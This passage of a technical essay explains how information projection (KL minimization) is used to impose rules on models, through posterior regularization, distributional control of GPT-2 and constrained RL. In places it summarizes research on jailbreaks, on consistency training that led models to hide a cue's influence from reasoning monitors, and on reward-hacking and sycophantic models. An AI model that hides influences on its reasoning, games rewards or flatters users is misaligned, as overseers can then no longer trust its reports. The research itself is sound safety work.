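Suppose the agent acts half the time and logs half its actions. Then $k\approx 0.495$, the odds of acting fall from 1 to 0.61, and the agent acts 38% of the time. If it had logged only 1% of its actions, $k$ would be about 4.18 and it would act 1.5% of the time. Acting becomes less frequent whether the rule raises or lowers the logging rate, because $k$ is positive whenever that rate changes. For the agent that logs half its actions, a rule requiring it to log exactly 5% would also reduce acting to 38%.

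Van Fraassen (1981), in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, discovered this effect in a puzzle about belief. Judy Benjamin, a soldier lost during a war game, thinks she is equally likely to be in Blue territory, which belongs to her own army, or Red territory. Within Red territory, she thinks the headquarters area and the other area are equally likely. Her base radios that if she is in Red territory, the probability that she is in the headquarters area is 3/4. If she adopts the beliefs closest to her old ones in KL divergence that satisfy this condition, her probability of being in Blue territory rises from 50% to 53.3%, even though the message seems to contain no information about which territory she is in.

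Peter Williams gave the best defence of this answer, in correspondence that van Fraassen reports. As the number in the message rises from 3/4 towards 1, the probability of Blue approaches 2/3. At 1, Judy learns that she is not in the other Red area, and ordinary conditioning on that fact also gives 2/3. If her beliefs should change continuously with the number in the message, the probability of Blue has to change before that number reaches 1. Similarly, if the agent must log every action, the projection is the filtered model, which deletes the unlogged actions and leaves the agent acting a third of the time.

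Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, object that KL minimization raises the probability of Blue for every message except one stating even odds. If Judy knew that some such message was coming, she could raise that probability before hearing it. They instead treat the message as a fact about her headquarters' beliefs, and condition on it in a larger model that includes those beliefs. Under their assumptions, including a uniform prior over what headquarters might believe, the probability of Blue stays at 1/2. They conclude that no mechanical rule can replace thinking about where the information came from.

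Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, argue that Jeffrey's rule already solves the puzzle by keeping the probability of being in Red territory fixed and changing only the probabilities within Red. Minimizing the divergence with its arguments reversed gives the same answer. In that direction, the penalty for correcting the conditional rate is weighted by the *old* probability of the condition, so changing that probability does not reduce the penalty. However, developers cannot use the reversed divergence for every rule, because it becomes infinite when a rule removes a behaviour completely.

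Sometimes the condition *should* become less likely. In one of Douven and Romeijn's examples, Kate suspects that Henry robbed a jeweller but doubts that he could shoot anyone. When an inspector tells her that if Henry was the robber he was also the shooter, she reasonably becomes less confident that he was the robber. McCutcheon adds in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin* that the same elimination can be described with different conditions. Ruling out the other Red area leaves Blue at 1/2 if the probability of Red is kept fixed, but raises it to 3/4 if the probability of Red headquarters is kept fixed instead. He argues that in the limiting case the right answer lies between 1/2 and 2/3.

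An agent's developer can choose what happens to unlogged actions by adding one more linear constraint. To turn them into logged actions, the developer can fix the rate of acting. To make the agent refrain from them instead, the developer can fix the rate of logged actions.

| | Start | 95% logging only | Rate of acting also fixed | Rate of logged actions also fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts and logs | 25% | 36.0% | 47.5% | 25.0% |
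| Acts without logging | 25% | 1.9% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Does not act | 50% | 62.1% | 50.0% | 73.7% |
| Cost in nats | 0 | 0.217 | 0.247 | 0.247 |

Either addition raises the divergence by only 0.03 nats, so KL provides little guidance about which one the developer wants. With the rate of acting fixed, the solution has a closed form. It multiplies the probability of logged actions by $m/s$ and the probability of unlogged actions by $(1-m)/(1-s)$, and leaves everything else unchanged.

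Fixing the rate of acting also gives the result a firmer theoretical basis, because it reduces the problem to Jeffrey's rule. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) shows that KL minimization almost never agrees with conditioning in a larger model unless the problem reduces in this way. Anubav Vasudevan interprets the KL answer as assuming that the message leaves out nothing relevant, a view McCutcheon rejects in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin* (2019). Even if the interpretation is wrong about beliefs, it is a useful warning to developers, because the projection can change any quantity they leave unconstrained.

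Averaging over prompts makes the side effect harder to notice. Suppose two prompts are equally common and the agent acts half the time on each. It logs 99% of its actions on the first and 50% on the second, and the rule requires 95% across both. The projection reaches 95% partly by changing how often the agent acts on each prompt. Acting rises to 52.3% on the first and falls to 38.5% on the second, where the agent still logs only 88% of its actions after the projection. Holding the overall rate of acting constant would not prevent this shift, so the developer has to hold the rate constant on each prompt.

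### The same behaviour in two contexts

In the essay example, the verdict should not depend on whether the student says she wrote the essay. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the model's distributions in the two contexts, and suppose the developer wants to replace both with a single distribution $q$. Equality is a linear constraint on the pair, so the set is convex. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that sum to 1, for example the frequencies of the two contexts, the average divergence is

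$$w_1\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_1)+w_2\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_2)=\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p_1(y)^{w_1}p_2(y)^{w_2}}$$

Dividing the denominator by its sum over all responses, $Z=\sum_y p_1(y)^{w_1}p_2(y)^{w_2}$, turns it into a probability distribution $g$, and the right-hand side becomes $\mathrm{KL}(q\|g)-\ln Z$. Its minimum is $-\ln Z$, reached when $q=g$, the normalized geometric mean of the two distributions. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) uses the same identity to train one model against several reference models. The formula for $g$ contains no unknown multiplier, but generating text from $g$ is still difficult.

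Suppose the model answers a question correctly 90% of the time when the user gives no opinion, and 60% of the time when the user suggests a wrong answer. With equal weights, the correct answer gets $\sqrt{0.9\times 0.6}\approx 0.735$ and the wrong one $\sqrt{0.1\times 0.4}=0.2$. After normalization, the model is correct 78.6% of the time in both contexts, with an average KL divergence of 0.067 nats from the original distributions. This raises accuracy for users who suggest a wrong answer but lowers it for users who give no opinion. If few users state an opinion, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 make that drop smaller, and the model is correct 88.3% of the time in both contexts.

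Invariance alone contains no information about which context is better. A developer who knows which is better can leave that context unchanged and copy its distribution to the other. This gives 90% in both contexts, with an average KL divergence of 0.113 nats, which is still small.

The developer must also decide how much of the response to equalize. If whole responses have to match, the geometric mean nearly eliminates any response that is very unlikely in either context. This includes "Your essay is strong", which makes sense only when the student has said that she wrote the essay. If only the verdicts have to match, the projection changes how often each verdict occurs but not the distribution of wordings within each verdict. For a yes/no property, the log-odds of the common rate are the weighted average of the two starting log-odds, which again gives 78.6% in the example.

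Consistency training usually takes its target responses from the better context, the clean prompt without a misleading cue, and trains the model to respond the same way when the cue is present. Irpan and colleagues tested the standard method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), by measuring how often models avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested. BCT raised this rate from 67.8% to 79.5% for Gemma 3 27B and from 86.0% to 89.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It did little or no harm to accuracy on the same test without suggestions, which rose from 81.4% to 82.3% for Gemma and fell from 90.3% to 89.1% for Gemini.

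The same method had a larger side effect when used against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate of attacks on one test fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but on another test the share of harmless, suspicious-looking requests that the model answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of this second drop to how they selected the final model, and expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would help.

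Copying whole responses can also hide the influence of a cue. A clean-prompt response never mentions the cue, so BCT trains the model not to mention it either. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that when a cue still changed the model's answer after training, BCT had made the model much less likely to mention it. A hidden influence is worse than an openly biased answer for anyone who monitors the model's reasoning.

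Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), an alternative to BCT, uses RL to match only how often the model gives the cued answer. On kinds of cue not used in training, it reduced cue-following at least as much as BCT without a significant fall in how often the models mentioned the cue. On the trained cue, one of the two models mentioned it less. The ideal projection onto equal rates would exactly preserve the mention rate among cue-following responses, because it leaves their relative odds unchanged, but real training does not guarantee this. RMCT needed only 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but it sampled 256 responses for each.

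RMCT's target can be the rate in one chosen context, or the lowest or mean rate across contexts. The mean differs slightly from the projection. In the example above, the mean would give 75% correct answers, while the projection gives 78.6%.

A more basic problem is that cues are sometimes right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with four consistency methods, including BCT and RMCT. They tested the models on questions they got wrong without help, suggesting either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. Training reduced both rates by about the same amount.

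A model constrained to behave identically with and without a cue must ignore correct cues too. A one-sided constraint would avoid this by requiring only that the model be correct at least as often with the cue as without it. This constraint is also linear once the rate of correct answers on the clean prompt is fixed. But the network can satisfy it only by recognizing which cues are correct, and when Gupta and colleagues made BCT's training targets depend on whether the cue was correct, the change mostly weakened the model's resistance to wrong cues.

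They also found that the effect often failed to transfer when the cue's position changed. All the training cues came before the question. When the cues came at the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the harmful cue-following. The projection doesn't guarantee transfer, because a constraint on one pair of prompts doesn't cover another pair.

Copying also assumes that the source behaviour is good. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency methods to 108 models they had trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how it is scored, but increased sycophancy. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of runs made sycophantic models less sycophantic. Most of the methods select or revise a model's own outputs instead of matching two contexts. Fine-tuning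 on those outputs without selection explained much of the improvement in behaviours other than sycophancy. The results are therefore stronger evidence that consistency training can be harmful than that cross-context constraints in particular can be.

### When independence breaks convexity

Some invariants require two features of a response to be statistically independent. Imagine that the shop's assistant handles complaints, and that it both apologizes and grants a refund 45% of the time, does neither 45% of the time, and does only one or only the other 5% of the time each. The shop wants an apology to reveal nothing about whether the customer will get a refund:

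$$P(\text{apology and refund})=P(\text{apology})\,P(\text{refund})$$

The right-hand side multiplies two quantities that training can change, so the constraint isn't linear, and the set isn't convex. An assistant that always shows both features satisfies the constraint, and so does one that never shows either, but an equal mixture of the two assistants violates it because the features become perfectly correlated.

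Here the closest compliant policy is not unique. The assistant can apologize and grant refunds independently, each 75% of the time or each 25% of the time, and the divergence is 0.498 nats either way. Minimizing KL divergence therefore does not determine whether refunds become more or less common. Keeping both rates at their original 50% gives a slightly higher divergence of 0.511 nats.

Fixing one of the two rates makes the constraint linear and the projection unique. If the shop requires refunds to stay at 50%, $P(\text{refund})$ is a constant, and the projected apology rate is also 50%. This is the two-context problem again, with refunded and refused customers as the contexts and a geometric mean as the solution.

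Requiring separate samples from two contexts to agree causes a similar problem. The probability that they match is the sum, over all responses, of the product of each response's probabilities in the two contexts. Perfect agreement is possible only if the model always gives the same response in both contexts. A model that is initially split evenly between "good" and "weak" therefore has two equally close solutions, always answering "good" or always answering "weak".

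Fairness in classification avoids this difficulty because the data fix one of the rates. The share of women among students doesn't depend on the classifier that grades their exams, so requiring the same distribution of grades for women and men is a linear constraint on its predictions. In *Beyond Adult and COMPAS*, Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues (2022) use this to make an existing classifier fairer by information projection, which tilts its predicted probabilities without retraining it. If the inputs do not record a person's group, a second classifier estimates it. They ran the method on more than a million records from Brazil's national high school exam, and its trade-off between accuracy and fairness was competitive with that of earlier methods.

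Invariants can also require equal rates among people with the same true label, such as equal pass rates for female and male students who deserved to pass. These rates are conditional, but the Judy Benjamin effect can't arise because the classifier doesn't affect how many students deserved to pass. The effect can arise when an invariant sets precision, for instance by requiring that 95% of the students who pass deserved to, because the classifier determines how many pass.

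Because there are only a few possible grades, a computer can normalize the adjusted probabilities and draw a grade immediately, but it can't do this for a language model's responses because there are too many possible ones.

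## Posterior regularization: project first, then fit the model

When a projected distribution covers too many outcomes to sample from directly, a developer can train a model to imitate it. Graça, Ganchev and Taskar introduced this approach in 2007 in *Expectation Maximization and Posterior Constraints*, and Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010) developed it under its present name in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*.

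Posterior regularization was designed for models with hidden variables, such as a tagger that learns parts of speech from untagged text. A common choice for this task is the hidden Markov model, which assumes that each tag depends only on the tag before it and each word only on its own tag. Training picks the weights that make the text most probable, which doesn't ensure that the hidden categories match real nouns and verbs. A linguist could help by requiring at least one verb per sentence, but building this rule into the model would break those independence assumptions, because each tag would then depend on whether a verb occurs anywhere else in the sentence.

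### The loop

The standard training method, expectation-maximization (EM), alternates two steps. It computes how probable each tagging is under the current weights, and then refits the weights as if those probabilities were real labels. Posterior regularization changes only the first step. Let $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ be the model's probability for tagging $y$ of sentence $x$ (its posterior), let $\phi(x,y)$ count the verbs, and let $\mathcal{C}$ contain the distributions in which $\phi$ averages at least $b$, here 1. Each round then runs

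$$\text{Project:}\quad q_{t+1} = \arg\min_{q\in\mathcal{C}} \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_t}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

$$\text{Fit:}\quad \theta_{t+1} = \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{q_{t+1}}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

The projection is an exponential tilt of the current posterior. Its multiplier is zero if the model already averages enough verbs and positive otherwise. With $L(\theta)$ as the log-probability of the training text, the two steps together climb the objective

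$$J(\theta) = L(\theta) - \min_{q\in\mathcal{C}} \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\big)$$

Neither step can lower $J$, although the loop can get stuck at a local maximum. The search for the multipliers can be approximate, and Graça and colleagues found that five to ten gradient steps per round were enough.

The projection takes little computation here because a verb count is a sum over positions. Tilting multiplies the factor for each verb tag by $e^\lambda$ and leaves the other factors alone, so the result is still a hidden Markov model, and the usual algorithm computes its averages exactly. That algorithm doesn't work for a neural language model, because the model conditions each token on all the earlier ones.

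Constraints can also conflict, or be impossible to satisfy on some sentences, so Ganchev and colleagues give two versions with slack. One lets the averages miss their bounds by a vector $\xi$ whose size is at most $\varepsilon$. The other sets no limit on the miss and penalizes it instead:

$$\min_{q,\,\xi}\; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta) + \sigma\|\xi\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_q[\phi] \ge b - \xi$$

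For every $\varepsilon$ there is a $\sigma$ that gives the same trained weights. With a single constraint, $\sigma$ caps the multiplier $\lambda$. Raising the compliance of the shop's assistant from 80% to 95% required $\lambda \approx 1.56$, so with $\sigma = 1$ the projection would stop at 91.6%.

### Where the model and the projection part

The constraint binds $q$, which exists only during training. What the developer keeps is $\pi_\theta$, and training has merely pulled that toward $\mathcal{C}$.

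A small example shows how far apart $q$ and the model can end up. Suppose the shop has 1,000 example replies, 60% of which obey a rule, and 1,000 further prompts without replies, on which it wants 90% compliance. For simplicity, suppose also that the model has a single adjustable number, its compliance rate on all prompts. Training on the examples alone sets this rate to 60%. The projection then gives a $q$ with 90% compliance on the further prompts, and fitting the model to both halves of the data averages the two rates to 75%. Repeating the two steps gives the same results, so the loop has converged with a compliant $q$ and a model 15 points below the target. Tripling the weight on the second half raises the model's rate only to 82.5%. A model that could distinguish the two kinds of prompt could match both rates.

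The gap can therefore come from data that conflict with the constraint or from a model too simple to satisfy both. It can also appear after training, because the loop imposes the constraint only on the training inputs. One remedy is to project again whenever the model makes a prediction.

Ganchev and colleagues tried this on word alignment, the task of finding which words in a sentence translate which words in its translation. Ordinary EM tends to attach four or five unrelated words to each rare word, so they required each source word to align with at most one target word on average. This constraint is easy to compute with, whereas summing over strictly one-to-one alignments is intractable. They trained on 100,000 English–French sentence pairs. The entropy of the model's translation table, a measure of how widely it spreads each word's probability over possible translations, fell from between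 2.0 and 2.6 bits to 0.6. No parameter in the model encodes a preference for one-to-one alignment, but training with the constraint moved the weights towards one. The effect was only partial, since projecting again at prediction time always improved the alignments.

Sometimes a second projection is impossible. In another experiment, they trained parsers for Bulgarian and Spanish by carrying over grammatical links from parsed English translations. Many of these links were wrong, so the constraint required the parser to reproduce an average of 90% of them in each sentence. In use, the parser has no English translation, so the constraint can't be applied and the parser relies on its weights alone. With 10,000 training sentences, their discriminative parser attached 66.9% of Bulgarian words and 70.6% of Spanish words to the right parent, compared with 63.8% and 67.6% for a baseline trained on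 partial parses that had been completed at random. Their generative parser beat its own baseline by 1.3 points in each language.

A third experiment measures the effect of the projection separately from that of the loop. Two classifiers used different features of the same names (the name itself or the words around it), and the constraint made them agree on what type of thing each name referred to. The projection is the normalized geometric mean of their predicted distributions, as it was for two contexts. With 500 labelled examples, an ordinary classifier scored 74.0%. Training the two classifiers separately and projecting only at the end gave 74.4%, while the full loop gave 76.4%.

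An earlier method, generalized expectation criteria, constrains the trained model directly by penalizing the gap between the model's averages and the targets. Its gradient contains the covariance between the constraint features and the model's features, which usually squares the running time for tagging models. Constraining an auxiliary distribution instead avoids this extra computation. Bellare, Druck and McCallum (2009), in *Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints*, derived the same objective from maximum entropy and found accuracy comparable to that of the direct method with less computation. This advantage is smaller for neural networks because policy-gradient RL can estimate the same covariance from samples.

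The loop alternates an information projection with a moment projection, which matches the model's averages to those of $q$. For a language model, the second step is supervised fine-tuning on responses drawn from $q$. But each round projects the *current* model, so without a likelihood term, later rounds don't use the reference model $\pi_0$. If the first fit were perfect, the model would equal the projection of $\pi_0$ and the loop would stop. With imperfect fits, each round's errors carry over into the next, and the final model can satisfy the constraints while being much further from $\pi_0$ than necessary.

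Maximum a posteriori policy optimization (2018) is an RL version of this alternation. The first step multiplies the current policy's action probabilities by an exponential of estimated future reward, and the second trains the network on the reweighted actions. Here the first step maximizes reward under a limit on the KL divergence from the current policy, and the size of that limit determines the Lagrange multiplier.

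### Choosing bounds in neural translation

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2017) brought the method to neural networks in *Prior Knowledge Integration for Neural Machine Translation using Posterior Regularization*. They wanted a Chinese–English system to use a dictionary and a table of known phrases, to produce translations of sensible length, and to cover every source word. Their coverage feature sums a penalty for each neglected source word, so its value varies widely between sentences, and no single bound $b$ suited them all. A loose bound often made training unstable.

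They therefore dropped the constraint set and defined the target directly:

$$Q(y|x) = \frac{e^{\gamma\cdot\phi(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\gamma\cdot\phi(x,y')}}$$

This resembles a tilt but lacks the factor $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, and it has no required average. Training adjusts the weights $\gamma$ along with the network, so the target also moves toward the network. The sums run over 80 sampled translations per sentence instead of all possible ones.

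On BLEU, a 0–100 score for overlap with human translations, the plain system scored 29.11, the best version with a constraint set 30.60 and the new version 32.51. The ability to use the coverage feature explains little of the new version's lead, since it still scored 32.29 against 30.60 when both versions used only the dictionary and the phrase table. The new version was better for improving translation, where nobody needed a guarantee about any average, but it gives up the bound that an invariant requires.

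This difficulty mostly doesn't arise for rules about rates, because a bound of 95% means the same on a short prompt as on a long one. It does arise when the constrained feature is a response's length or an unbounded harm score.

### The same plan for a pretrained language model

Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), by Khalifa and colleagues, also projects first and fits second, but it projects only once, from $\pi_0$, so the target stays fixed however badly the network fits it. The method is now mainly of historical interest, but its two algorithms show clearly which steps take the most work.

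The first algorithm finds the multipliers. In one example, a version of GPT-2 that generated biographies wrote about women only 7.4% of the time, when the target was 50%.

1. Draw 20,000 biographies from $\pi_0$, of which about 1,480 will be about women.
2. Give each one the weight $e^{\lambda\phi(y)}$, which is $e^\lambda$ if it is about a woman and 1 otherwise.
3. Compute the weighted share of women, which estimates their share under the tilted distribution.
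4. Adjust $\lambda$ by gradient descent until the squared gap between this share and 0.5 is below 0.01.

The search uses the same batch for every value of $\lambda$ it tries. With one yes/no feature, no search is needed, because the formula for the multiplier gives $\lambda = \ln(0.926/0.074) \approx 2.53$. Each biography of a woman then counts 12.5 times as much as any other biography, and the divergence is 0.65 nats.

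The weights are so unequal that the 20,000 reweighted biographies carry about as much information as 5,500 drawn from the target itself. The loss of information is far worse for rare features. The word "Vampire" appeared in about nine of every 100,000 texts from the original GPT-2, so a batch of 20,000 would contain roughly two such texts, and any multiplier for the word would depend on those two.

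The stopping rule is also loose. A squared gap of 0.01 is a gap of ten percentage points, so a search starting from $\lambda = 0$ could stop at a target with only 40% women.

The second algorithm trains the network. If samples from the target $p^*$ were available, this would be ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Since they are not, the algorithm samples from another policy, the proposal $\rho$, and corrects for the difference with weights:

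$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y p^*(y)\ln\pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho}\left[\frac{p^*(y)}{\rho(y)}\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

1. Set both the network $\pi_\theta$ and the proposal $\rho$ equal to $\pi_0$.
2. Sample texts from $\rho$ and compute the weight $P(y)/\rho(y)$ for each, where $P(y) = \pi_0(y)e^{\lambda\phi(y)}$ is the target before normalization.
3. Adjust $\theta$ to raise the log-probability of each text in proportion to its weight.
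4. After 20,480 texts, estimate how far $\pi_\theta$ and $\rho$ each are from the target. If the network is closer, make it the new proposal.

The update in step 3 can use $P$ in place of $p^*$ because the missing constant only rescales the step size. The comparison in step 4 requires the constant, which a running average of the weights provides.

If every text must satisfy a rule, the target is the filtered model, so there is no multiplier to find, and texts that break the rule get a weight of zero and contribute nothing to training. At first, the proposal is still $\pi_0$, and if the rule requires the word "Vampire", only about two of the first 20,480 samples contain it. As the proposal improves, more of its samples do. Khalifa and colleagues compared training with and without updating the proposal on "US", "Paris" and "Vampire", and found that updating it helped most with the rarest words.

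### What the experiments found

Seventeen of the experiments imposed a rule on every text. Nine required a particular word, four required a word from a list for a given topic, and four required a classifier to assign a label such as "very positive". The starting model was GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, and the texts were at most 40 tokens long. The longest training run took about 72 hours on two GPUs.

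RL on compliance alone quickly reached high compliance, but produced repetitive phrases such as "high quality performance high quality performance". With $P(y)$ as the reward, the expected reward is highest for a policy that always gives the single most probable allowed text. In the "very positive" experiment, all 10,000 samples were the same sentence, a newspaper's thanks to its supporters.

A third baseline, RL with a KL penalty, complied slightly more often than GDC on average, but it was less stable and often lost diversity. In the same experiment, two sentences made up almost 8,000 of its 10,000 samples. The ideal policy under its objective is a tilt of $\pi_0$ that keeps the odds among allowed texts, so the objective itself does not explain the loss of diversity. One possible cause is that the training settings adjusted the penalty to hold the divergence near 6 nats. For a word as common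 as "US", which appears in 0.7% of texts, full compliance requires only 5.0 nats, so such a controller would keep weakening the penalty and let the policy move further from $\pi_0$ than necessary.

GDC stayed closest to GPT-2, came closest to the target, and had the best diversity overall, but its average compliance was still below 100% when training stopped. It also fell short of the required rate when the constraint specified one.

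| Requirement | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | about 36% |
| Four professions at once: science | 40% | 1.5% | about 20% |
| art | 40% | about 10% | 31.6% |
| sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Scientists only, half of them women: science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
| women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |

The loose stopping rule might explain much of the first shortfall, but not why science missed its target by almost 20 points, since the rule allows an error of at most ten. The largest misses were for the features that started out rarest, which suggests that the fitting stage caused them.

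To test whether sampling noise was responsible, Khalifa and colleagues removed it by fine-tuning GPT-2 on exact samples from the filtered model. They drew a million texts from GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing". They held out 500 of these for validation and trained on the rest. Every training text contained the word, but only 56% of the fine-tuned model's own texts did at the point where it best predicted the held-out texts. Further training raised this share only by overfitting.

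Khalifa and colleagues read this as a sign that a network has difficulty obeying some rules strictly without moving far from the original model. The result is limited evidence for that, because 4,100 short texts are few, and a larger set might have allowed more training before overfitting began. The result does show that training on exact samples from the projection does not guarantee a compliant network. They also mention an extreme case, in which a rule accepts half of all sentences based on a hash, a scrambled numerical code computed from the text. The projection would be only 0.69 nats from the original model, but a network would have almost no pattern to learn. For rules that a program can check, later work on guaranteed generation ensures compliant output by discarding any noncompliant text the trained network generates.

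### What recent work has kept

The fitting algorithm is still used as a component of other methods. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) includes distributional policy gradient, the basis of GDC's second algorithm, as a way to learn a proposal. The trained network then supplies useful samples, so its imperfect compliance matters less.

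Recent work also still discusses the full method of estimating a tilt and then training a policy on it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) suggests that a developer could adapt such methods to give a model a prescribed mix of $K$ stances on each prompt, using $K-1$ constraints because the shares must add up to one. Existing experiments that vary the prompt have imposed only one constraint per prompt. Imposing several would multiply the work, since every prompt needs its own samples.

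Other recent methods keep a target distribution but do not use multipliers. *MaD-RL* (2026) samples several completions for a prompt, counts how many fall into each category, such as each answer language, and rewards completions according to how the counts differ from the desired frequencies. When the desired frequencies were unequal, rewards derived from KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence came closer to them than rewards derived from squared distance. RL for correctness alone settled on a single category, which differed between two runs.

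Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, explain why the reward must distinguish between completions. Group relative policy optimization, a common RL method, subtracts the group's average reward from each completion's reward. If every completion receives the same score for how well the whole group matches the target, every result is zero and the model learns nothing. Their method instead scores each outcome by how much the model over- or under-produces it. This substantially reduced the mismatch on target distributions unseen in training and largely preserved the model's general abilities.

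These methods are simpler than GDC, and they suit targets with a few countable categories. But a frequency target specifies only how often each category appears. If the target is that half of all biographies be about women, a model could meet it by repeating one biography of a woman, whereas the projection keeps the original relative probabilities of all the biographies of women.

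## Constrained reinforcement learning as a projection of the unconstrained optimum

Posterior regularization balances a constraint against how well a model explains its data, while constrained reinforcement learning balances it against a reward. When the training objective also includes a KL penalty, the best compliant policy is again an information projection, but of the unconstrained optimum $\pi_r$ rather than the reference model $\pi_0$.

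### From reward to projection

For a single prompt, the standard objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The weight $\beta$ is the amount of reward that a nat of divergence must earn to be worthwhile. Because $r(y) = \beta\ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm of the divergence:

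$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominators add up to some number $Z$, which is usually not 1. Dividing them by $Z$ gives a proper distribution,

$$\pi_r(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$$

Since $Z$ is the same for every policy, $J$ is highest when $\pi = \pi_r$. Dymetman proves in the paper on binary rewards that, within any set of policies, the policy with the highest $J$ is the one closest to $\pi_r$. If the set consists of the policies that satisfy an invariant, that policy is the I-projection of $\pi_r$.

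Suppose the shop now trains its assistant on customer ratings, with a reward of 0.1 for response A, 0 for B and 0.2 for either kind of code, and sets $\beta = 0.1$.

| Response | Reward | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_r$ | 95% compliance | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: declines and points to the sale | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.433 | 0.778 | 0.819 |
| B: declines in one line | 0 | 0.30 | 0.096 | 0.172 | 0.181 |
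| C: invents a code | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.353 | 0.0375 | 0 |
| D: reveals the staff code | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.118 | 0.0125 | 0 |
| Objective, relative to $\pi_r$ | | −0.024 | 0 | −0.044 | −0.064 |

Customers like codes, so training lowers compliance from 80% to 53%. The projection removes the codes but keeps the preference for A over B that the assistant also learned. The odds of A to B were 5 to 3 before training and are about 4.5 to 1 afterwards, with or without the rule.

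### The order of the steps and the price of the rule

The identity implies that, in the ideal case, a developer gets the same policy by imposing the constraint during training as by training without it and then projecting the result.

If a rule requires full compliance, the developer can also project before training. Filtering $\pi_0$ and then training on the ratings gives 0.819 for A and 0.181 for B, as in the table, because deleting forbidden responses and reweighting allowed ones give the same result in either order. With a rate constraint, the order matters. To bring the original assistant to 95% compliance, the shop multiplies its odds of compliance by 4.75. If the shop then trains on the ratings, compliance falls to 84%, and it has to find a new multiplier. If it starts from $\pi_r$ instead, the correct multiplier is 16.9.

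Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, describe a 2024 method by Wachi and colleagues that uses this freedom by first training a model on helpfulness and then adjusting it for safety. The method requires the right multiplier in advance. Its error bound includes the gap between the right multiplier and the one used, and that gap can be arbitrarily large.

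The identity also shows that imposing an invariant lowers the objective from $\beta \ln Z$ by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|\pi_r)$. For a rule that every response must obey, this reduction is $\beta\ln(1/s_r)$, where $s_r$ is the compliance rate of $\pi_r$. At $\beta = 0.1$, requiring full compliance lowers the objective by 0.022 units of reward if the trained model already complies 80% of the time. If it complies once in 10,000 responses, the reduction is 0.92, nearly the whole range of a reward that runs from 0 to 1.

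Imposing the constraint lowers the objective, and only part of that loss is lost reward. In the shop's case, average reward falls by 0.056 and the divergence penalty rises by 0.008, so the objective falls by 0.064.

A smaller $\beta$ can increase the loss from imposing a rule, because it also changes $\pi_r$. At $\beta = 0.01$, training pushes the assistant so strongly toward codes that it complies only 0.01% of the time, and the loss rises to 0.091. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the loss approaches 0.1, the gap between the best reward overall and the best reward the rule allows.

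### Constrained decision processes and moving multipliers

Reinforcement learning researchers usually formulate this problem differently, as a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, and rewards. The constrained version adds costs, each with a limit on its expected total, and the task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward within those limits. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The reward and costs are usually computed when the response is finished.

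Let $g(y)$ be a safety score whose average must be at least $b$. The standard approach folds the constraint into the objective with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, forming the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] - b\big)$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, maximizing $L$ is ordinary training with the reward $r + \lambda g$. Here $\lambda$ is in units of reward, so the exponent of the tilted policy contains $\lambda/\beta$ where earlier formulas had $\lambda$.

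Let $D(\lambda)$ be the maximum of $L$ over all policies. It is at least the constrained optimum, because the added term is zero or positive for a compliant policy. The best multiplier minimizes $D$. If at least one policy strictly satisfies every constraint, the minimum of $D$ equals the constrained optimum, and training with that multiplier gives the projection. For 95% compliance, the shop needs a bonus of 0.283 for each response without a code. This bonus is also the rate at which the best achievable objective falls as the compliance requirement rises, so raising the requirement by another percentage point would lower the objective by about 0.003.

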